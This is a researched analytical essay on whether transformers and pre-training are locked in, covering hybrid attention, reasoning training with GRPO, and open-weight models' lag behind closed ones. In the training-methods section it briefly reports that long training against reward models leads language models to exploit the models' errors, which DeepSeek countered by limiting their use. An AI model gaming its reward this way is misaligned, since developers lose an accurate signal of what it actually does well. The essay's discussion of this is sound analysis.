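Recurrent layers have replaced most, but not all, of the attention layers in these five models. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* that purely recurrent models are generally worse than transformers at handling long texts and recalling details. By the test set out at the start, recurrence is therefore still an addition to the transformer, not a replacement.

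### MiniMax's changes of direction

Not all model families have moved steadily away from full attention, in which each token can draw on all earlier ones. The Chinese company MiniMax started 2025 with a hybrid model that had seven linear attention layers for every full attention layer. By October it had released MiniMax-M2, which uses full attention in every layer. MiniMax-M3, released in June 2026, has three layers of full attention and 57 of sparse attention.

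In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, MiniMax's head of pre-training, explains the first reversal. The early hybrid seemed as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that links several facts. MiniMax devised new measures of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether the measures would still be reliable for even larger models. Detecting a difference on harder tasks also takes far more computation, which is a drawback for a design meant to save it.

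Sun's other reasons concern tools. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding when the computer stored its memory in fewer digits. It also needed new software for prefix caching, which reuses work when many requests begin with the same text, and for speculative decoding, in which a component that uses little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them. Sun thought all these problems could be solved. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, likewise regards them as limits of current implementations rather than of all efficient forms of attention.

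MiniMax also tried a hybrid version of M2 with some sliding-window layers, in which each token draws on only the most recent part of the text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that full attention scored 85.5 on a test of general knowledge and the hybrid 85.6. On a test of finding the most common words in a text, both versions scored 99 at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72, a difference that tests on short texts alone would not have shown.

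The sparse attention in M3 keeps the whole text available but, for each token, applies ordinary attention to only part of it. A small scoring layer divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and picks 16 of them for each token, which is about 0.2 per cent of a million-token text. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 109 billion weights with and without sparse attention, and found that the sparse version performed about as well with 28 times less computation for attention at a million tokens. They chose sparse attention partly to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible.

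MiniMax changed its attention layers twice in 18 months, so it was evidently not tied to one design of attention. But full attention benefited from mature tools in 2025, and the design that replaced it in 2026 could use many of the same tools.

### Converting trained transformers

Training a large hybrid from scratch is expensive, and a company that already has a good transformer would have to pay for pre-training twice. Several research groups have therefore developed ways to convert a trained transformer into a hybrid. Lan and colleagues' method has four steps.

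1. For each attention layer, they train a linear attention layer to imitate its output.
2. They connect each pair through a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the output comes from the original layer. Every gate starts at 1.
3. They adjust all the gates together on texts with hidden passwords that the model must recall. A penalty pushes the gates towards 0, so a gate stays high only where the original layer is needed.
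4. They keep full attention in the layers with the highest gates, use linear attention in the rest, and train the result further to behave like the original.

Choosing the layers takes 20 million tokens of training text, while three earlier methods used between 234 million and 50 billion. The 20 million does not include the further training in the last step.

Conversion doesn't always work. It didn't for MiniMax's sliding-window version of M2, even after the company continued pre-training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Sun attributes this to the model's retrieval patterns, which formed early in pre-training and could hardly be changed by later training. Lan and colleagues try to avoid this problem by finding the layers that matter most for recall and leaving them unchanged. In their tests on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, this method preserved long-text recall well.

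Converting a trained transformer into another architecture reduces the switching cost c in the displacement condition, because the developer keeps much of what the original training produced. Conversion is a gateway technology, like the rotary converter in early electricity supply. But someone has to train the transformer first, so cheap conversion may also give developers a reason to keep training transformers.

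### A wager on the word "transformer-like"

Rush has a bet with another researcher, Jonathan Frankle, about whether the transformer will last. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model holds the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Rush bet against the transformer because he was interested in S4, an early state space model, and wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. But he told Potts that he expected to lose.

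The bet is still open and is due in less than four weeks. Recorded forecasts that the transformer will win range from 64 per cent on the betting site Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* to 98 per cent for a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024). The forecasts may differ partly because people define "transformer" differently. According to one Manifold user, Rush counts a mixture of experts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. Another user asked about hybrids with state space layers and got no clear ruling.

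The eleven leading open-weight models in the survey by Tan and colleagues show how much depends on the definition.

| A model is transformer-like if ... | Models that qualify |
|---|---|
| some of its layers use attention | 11 |
| attention is its only way of handling context | 6 |
| in every layer, each token can look at all earlier tokens | 1 |
| each query also has its own keys and values, as in 2017 | 0 |

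The loosest definition is probably closest to ordinary usage. A similar Manifold question, *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, has a more explicit definition, which requires attention but allows various modifications. On that reading, Frankle is very likely to win. A supporter of the turnover argument could reply that in 2017, a model with recurrence in three-quarters of its layers would have looked like a new architecture. Both descriptions are accurate, so asking which parts have changed is more informative than asking whether the name still fits.

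Diffusion language models raise a different problem of definition. They start from text that is partly or wholly hidden or scrambled and improve many tokens at once, instead of writing from left to right. Potts asked Rush whether diffusion would count as a departure from the transformer. Rush wasn't sure, because a diffusion model can consist mostly of transformer layers and differ mainly in how developers train it. A switch to diffusion could therefore change the training method but keep the architecture. The survey by Tan and colleagues covers only models that write one token at a time, so it would not show such a switch.

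### Merit or lock-in

Attention has lasted since 2017, but a method can last because it is good or because it is hard to replace. Concern about the second possibility predates today's chatbots. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, first released in 2020, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) used software to sort a large collection of AI preprints by topic. They found that topic diversity had stagnated, and that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. They warned of premature lock-in to a flawed design, which David had described in the case of the QWERTY keyboard.

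That study was about deep learning in general. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, made a similar argument about transformers, which had by then spread well beyond language. The five best programs on the largest image classification benchmark were transformers, and had displaced convolutional networks, the type that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. They listed path dependence among the risks of using one architecture for everything, and suggested that path dependence might partly explain the transformer's success with images.

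One of the transformer's inventors, now chief technology officer of the Japanese company Sakana AI, has said he is "sick" of transformers, according to a headline shared on Hacker News (*'Attention is all you need' coauthor says he's 'sick' of transformers*). This suggests that the field feels narrow to one insider, but it is not evidence that anything better exists.

Narrowing alone doesn't establish lock-in, since researchers would also converge on a method that was the best available. Lock-in, as defined here, requires that people pass over a better alternative because switching would be too expensive or difficult. Klinger and colleagues measured the loss of diversity and did not try to show that researchers had passed over a better design.

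The argument that the transformer has lasted on merit is that developers have tried the alternatives at full scale and adopted them where they helped. In 2022 Rush expected to lose his bet because very large training runs have to be planned years ahead, which makes developers cautious, and because chipmakers would build the transformer into their hardware. Developers have been less cautious than he expected. Recurrent layers now make up most of the context-handling layers in models with trillions of weights, and Nvidia's Nemotron models use Mamba, a descendant of the S4 model that inspired his bet.

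Researchers also have some direct evidence of what attention is good for. Ai2, an American research institute, compared its Olmo Hybrid model with a transformer token by token. The hybrid was better at predicting words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs, and at tracking which person a pronoun refers to. Its advantage almost disappeared where the next word repeated something earlier in the text, which a transformer can look up. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), a survey of alternatives, also finds that combining state space and attention layers often works better than either alone. If so, developers keep some attention because it does something that recurrent layers do badly.

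This explains why attention survives, but not why many models still use nothing else. MiniMax returned to full attention partly on merit, because the alternative performed poorly on reasoning at scale, and partly because the alternative lacked software. The software gap reflects increasing returns to adoption, since full attention had better tools largely because more people had used it. Sun writes that linear attention should in theory take less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but that it leaves much of a GPU's capacity idle without very careful programming.

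A good experiment would separate the two causes by training both designs at several sizes, with equal tuning effort, and recording the arithmetic and time each needs. If an alternative needed less arithmetic for the same quality but ran more slowly, tools and chips would be holding it back, whereas if it needed more of both, it would be a worse design. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) makes the comparison fairer by giving its models nearly the same number of weights, although the version with Mamba-2 layers is 5 to 8 per cent larger than the full-attention model. Even a perfect comparison would cover only designs that somebody has already developed. An architecture that nobody has tuned or trained at scale may look poor for that reason alone, and Sun's account suggests that finding out whether it is any good is expensive even for a company that wants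 to know.

As attention layers become easier to convert to other kinds, developers' choices provide another test of why they keep attention. They should drop it if they keep it mainly because they have invested so much in it, but convert most layers and leave a few alone if they keep it for its ability to look things up. The recurrent hybrids released so far fit the second pattern, though most of their developers chose the mix before training instead of converting an existing model.

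## New training methods: replacement or addition

Premise 2 covers training methods as well as architectures. Since 2022, developers have made two large changes to how they train language models, first to turn them into chatbots and then to make them reason at length before answering. Both times they kept pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token.

### The sequence of training stages

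A base model, which has had only pre-training, continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning, the main form of supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from different data.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. According to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning became widely adopted.

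A reward model makes mistakes, and long training can teach a language model to exploit them. Mathematics and programming allow a more reliable check, because a program can compare an answer with the correct one or run code against tests. Reasoning training applies reinforcement learning to such tasks and has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers had already found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a request could improve answers. Schiestle and Imbrie describe OpenAI's o1 as the model that brought this technique into training.

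### How reasoning training works

DeepSeek's algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives each one a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates how far each answer was above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

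To see the effect, imagine a model that can either factorise an equation, which always works, or guess, which never does. A single weight θ sets the probability of factorising, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which starts at 25 per cent. Raising θ slightly raises the logarithm of the probability of factorising by 0.75 times as much, and lowers that of guessing by 0.25 times as much. Multiplying these effects by the advantages and averaging over the 16 answers gives the change in θ:

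(4 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 12 × 0.58 × 0.25)/16 = 0.43

With a step size of 1, θ rises from −1.10 to −0.67 and p rises from 25 to 34 per cent. Two more rounds would bring p to about 45 and then 58 per cent. Real training uses far smaller steps and limits the size of each update.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6 per cent chance of getting any of the 16 right. Reasoning training therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes, and pre-training supplies it.

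### From o1 to common practice

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. The accuracy of o1 rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI gave few details of the method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

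DeepSeek published its method four months later. It had applied reasoning training directly to its DeepSeek-V3 base model, without fine-tuning it first, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly went back to check earlier steps.

With this model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek tested whether reasoning training could replace supervised fine-tuning. It could for mathematics, but R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore brought fine-tuning back for the final model, R1, and reported scores after each stage.

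| Model | Most recent stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | User preference (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reasoning training alone | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on readable examples of reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reasoning training | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on selected model answers and other data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
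| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The extra stages added only two points in mathematics but made the model far better at following instructions and writing answers that people like. DeepSeek also kept reward models based on preferences, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

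Other developers soon took up reasoning training. Morrison, Smith and Strubell wrote in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (May 2026) that models with long written reasoning were "rapidly becoming the default paradigm". *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with checkable rewards standard for improving mathematical reasoning. These are researchers' judgements rather than counts of models, but developers' reports fit them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that can reason at two levels of effort or answer without reasoning. Ai2 released its Olmo 3 models in "Think" and "Instruct" versions.

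### How much computation reinforcement learning takes

Some developers publish the GPU time they spend on each stage of training. The table gives the share spent on post-training, which includes both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Model | Post-training share of GPU time in the final run |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct (2025) | 0.6% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | 1.6% |
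| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | 7.9% |

The shares are calculated from GPU-hours in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *EngGPT2* (2026) and the paper by Morrison and colleagues. The Olmo figures count one stage of fine-tuning as part of the base, because both versions share it. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the Think version's post-training, because the model wrote answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens. When Morrison and colleagues included experiments and failed runs for the whole Olmo 3 family, reinforcement learning took 17 per cent of GPU time. GPU time somewhat overstates the arithmetic, because the chips that updated the weights spent about three-quarters of the time idle, waiting for answers.

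The largest developers may well spend a bigger share. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue that leading laboratories are concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning and getting major gains in ability from it. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on such scaling as thin.

An experiment with chess suggests that the best share of computation to spend on reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human games and then on puzzles with checkable solutions. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget increased. But even with a very large share, reinforcement learning would not replace pre-training as long as it needs a pre-trained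 model to start from.

### Which changes replaced something

By the test set out earlier, a new method is an addition if it couldn't do the job without the old one.

| Change | Relation to older methods | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Follows pre-training | Addition |
| RLHF | Follows instruction tuning | Addition |
| Reasoning training | Follows pre-training, usually with fine-tuning in between | Addition |
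| Automatic answer checks | Do the reward model's job in mathematics and code | Replacement for those tasks |
| GRPO | Does the same job as an earlier algorithm, PPO | Replacement at DeepSeek |
| Grading by the language model itself | Does the job of a separate reward model | Replacement in DeepSeek-V4 |
| On-policy distillation | Does the job of a mixed reinforcement learning stage | Replacement in DeepSeek-V4 |

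PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, about the same size as the language model, to predict rewards. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Other developers have already altered GRPO. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because this magnifies trivial differences when all the answers in a group are equally correct.

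In on-policy distillation, a single model learns from several specialists. DeepSeek trains more than ten of them, in areas such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning and GRPO. The final model then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. Distillation replaced one reinforcement learning stage, but DeepSeek kept another, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes the rest of post-training as largely the same as for the previous model. DeepSeek also more than doubled its pre-training, from 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 to 33 trillion for the larger V4 model.

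*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) challenges the division of training into stages. It tests a method that mixes text-prediction data into reinforcement learning, and finds that the method scores higher than separate stages on a test of generalisation for almost all computing budgets. Both approaches start from the same pre-trained models, so the method would merge the later stages but keep pre-training.

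A more radical replacement has happened in board games. AlphaGo started by imitating human games, but its successor AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself. Shen and colleagues explain that this is not yet practical for language because there are far too many possible answers and an untrained model would almost never earn a reward.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

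A new training method can change the field deeply without replacing pre-training. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, it gives developers a second source of progress. If it only draws out abilities the base model already has, pre-training still limits what models can do.

The usual test is to give the base model many attempts at a problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do almost as well as a version trained with reinforcement learning if researchers choose only the first two tokens of its answer. DeepSeek's explanation is that V3's pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics, code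 and written reasoning.

School arithmetic is an easy test, though, and a model with 64 attempts may sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) tested a model on a harder task, simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model found short, valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. What it learned also worked on circuits with new variables. In a more realistic setting, Cursor found that its coding model's best result over several attempts improved along with its average. If reinforcement learning had only made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, the average should have risen with little change in the best result.

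*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looks for new abilities inside the network. It identifies 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. Many others were present from the start and grew stronger. This is weaker evidence than the circuit experiment, because a feature that was not detected early on may still have been present.

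Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), reinforcement learning improves simple skills that the base model already has, which lets the model produce chains of reasoning it did not produce before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time. It would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If practice on easier problems raised its success at each step to 90 per cent, it would almost certainly solve the problem within 16 attempts.

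The chess experiment found both effects. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened some wrong ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that reinforcement learning mainly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

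Both sides can accept that the results of new training methods depend heavily on pre-training. Shen and colleagues could predict a chess model's performance after reinforcement learning from its loss after pre-training. Cursor found a similar relationship when it gave a coding model three different amounts of further pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. Reasoning training also seems a poor substitute for factual knowledge. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) claims that its model's reasoning is comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, but reports that its knowledge of the world is narrower than that of leading closed models, which it attributes to a smaller total amount of training computation.

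### Fast change on a lasting base

Training recipes only partly support premise 2. They change quickly, and developers discard particular algorithms and reward models, but the largest changes have added stages to pre-training without replacing it. Pre-training's survival is not in itself evidence of lock-in, since nobody has yet shown a better way to give a language model its starting abilities.

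However, each added stage may make pre-training harder to abandon. Morrison and colleagues note that a project that only does pre-training needs one major cycle of experiments, whereas Olmo 3 needed at least six. Experiments and failed runs took 82 per cent of Olmo 3's GPU time. If a replacement for pre-training produced a very different base model, developers would probably have to repeat much of that work.

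Moving to another base model of the same kind is much easier. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, another company's open-weight model, as the base for Composer 2, then trained it further with its own pre-training and reinforcement learning. Base models can therefore turn over quickly while the method that produces them stays the same.

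## How quickly rivals and open-weight models catch up

Premise 3 of the argument from turnover is that rivals and open-weight models soon match the leader. Recent estimates put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through a provider. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers measure the lag.

### Measuring the lag

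The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and count the months between their releases. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on this index. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier, on 18 November 2025, and scored 153.5.

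The same scores give a longer lag when it is measured as the time open-weight developers took to catch up with a particular model. Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to pass OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and had come out 8.4 months earlier. This lag is longer because GPT-5 was already more than three months old when Gemini 3 Pro overtook it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes both measures from a forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach today's best model, which can only be forecast for now.

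Epoch AI itself estimates that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random selections of the benchmark results, and treated two models as level if the open-weight one came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

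### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Two government bodies have done their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only the ability to attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the same field was six to seven months in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

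The newest estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 |
| ECI, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
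| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields (CAISI) | May 2026 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, overall ability (CAISI) | July 2026 | 6 |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Cyber tasks (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap had narrowed, while Epoch AI's average rose slightly. CAISI reported in May only that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months, and its next assessment found a shorter lag. The Decoder's headline about the May report, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, went further than the report did.

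### Why the estimates disagree

GLM-5.2 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on some of CAISI's public tests, scoring 98.6 per cent against 100 on a mathematics test and 91.4 against 95.5 on graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. PortBench is private, meaning that developers have not seen its questions. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may tune their models to public tests more than other developers do.

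A test's difficulty probably also affects how large the gap looks, since good models' scores can't differ much when all of them are above 90 per cent. On ExploitBench, a public but much harder test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent.

Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, some testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose software may make the models perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

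An eight-month lag can make a large practical difference. CAISI combines its test results using a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

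Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the measured one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI. They allow for 114 days between Anthropic finishing training Mythos and releasing Fable. Adding 114 days to a four-month lag would nearly double it, although open-weight developers also take some time to release their models after training.

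The choice of index can change whether the lag appears to be shrinking. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended a line through the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was still three months behind.

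Cloutier and colleagues prefer to divide the record into eras, each with its own benchmarks. In their account, a leading company opens a gap with a new kind of model, and others then work out how it did so and catch up. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). They conclude that the time halves with every era. However, open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests. With only three eras, the trend depends heavily on which model marks the start of each. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks the gap is holding steady at about six months.

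A model can also catch up in one field and not in another. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks ten weeks later. But when UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on cyber tasks, it was well behind. In ExploitBench's 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code they like. The best models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

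### Changes of leader

The top companies follow one another much more closely. The table lists each model that took first place in Epoch AI's index between November 2025 and April 2026.

| Date | Model | Company | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
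| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

GPT-5 was the previous leader, so the leading company changed four times in 107 days. This fits Evans's observation that the top companies overtake one another every few weeks. But most of the gains from one leader to the next are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The plausible range for GPT-5.2 Pro's score runs from 150 to 163. The table is therefore better evidence that Google and OpenAI were roughly level than that the lead really changed four times.

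Only two companies appear in it. Anthropic's models never reached first place on this index during these months, yet Cloutier and colleagues describe the market for agents as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index on 1 September were closed and the next four were open.

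### Why followers keep up

Followers catch up despite having far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay discusses whether followers can make up for having less computation by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or learning from the leaders' models.

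It is doubtful about the first, because testing new methods takes a lot of computation and the richest companies can pay the highest salaries. Copying clearly happens. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months, and several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Researchers also take knowledge to new employers. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their methods, and researchers move in both directions. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. This is a rough lower limit on the lag when a follower has to start a new training run, and the shortest estimates are close to three months.

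Distillation, in which a developer sends many requests to a stronger model and trains its own model on the replies, helps followers more than leaders. DeepSeek did this with its own R1. A student model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 for R1, while one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. About 4 billion tokens of replies can be enough, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A guess in Epoch AI's essay is that distillation cuts the computation a follower needs severalfold, but by less than ten times.

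A simple calculation shows why a company with much less computation can stay a fixed number of months behind. Suppose that effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows by a factor G each year for everyone, and that a follower always has k times less of it than the leader. Then

lag in years = log k / log G

If the leader has 10 times the follower's effective computation (k = 10) and effective computation grows tenfold a year (G = 10), the follower is a year behind. If distillation makes up a factor of four, k falls to 2.5 and the lag to 4.8 months. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that followers can keep a steady lag with fewer resources than leaders. They also show that the lag can shrink without the gap in computation narrowing. If G rose to 100, the lag would halve to 2.4 months, but the leader would still have 2.5 times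 as much effective computation as the follower.

Falling costs also help. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If someone needs only a fixed level of ability, open-weight models are therefore almost guaranteed to reach it, as long as methods keep improving and somebody keeps releasing weights.

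### What could stop them

A growing difference in computing power would lengthen the lag. American companies are building very large data centres, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening. Leaders could also pull away by using their best models to speed up their own research, especially if they didn't release those models, because followers then couldn't train their own models on the outputs.

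Lambert argues that distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because models then learn more from their own attempts than from a teacher. The investment firm Sequoia disagrees. In *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, it argues that every advance at the frontier creates another teacher, and that enforcement will make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. Both may be right, since reinforcement learning works better from a strong starting model and distillation is a cheap way to get one.

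How far open-weight models lag also depends on whether companies are willing to release weights. Meta, once the leading advocate of open models, moved towards closed releases and then said it would eventually open some of its next models. If the strongest companies behind the leaders stopped publishing their weights, open-weight models would fall further behind even while closed rivals kept catching up.

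### Imitation and diversity

Fast catch-up is good evidence against lock-in to a single company. A company whose lead lasts only a few months cannot rely on having the best model to keep its customers, and would need some other source of switching costs. But imitation can entrench the method being copied, because methods too have increasing returns to adoption. Suppose a method is worth 10 alone and each laboratory using it adds 1. By the displacement condition, a rival method must be worth more than 11 if one laboratory uses the established one, and more than 20 if ten do.

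Lambert describes Chinese laboratories building on one another's innovations, which lets them converge on new standards much faster. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a stronger claim from people the writer spoke to, that DeepSeek supplies a base model close to the frontier and other companies close the remaining gap through post-training. If so, China relies heavily on one company to discover really new methods. But the claim is second-hand, and it fits Moonshot and Z.ai badly, since they pre-train large models of their own.

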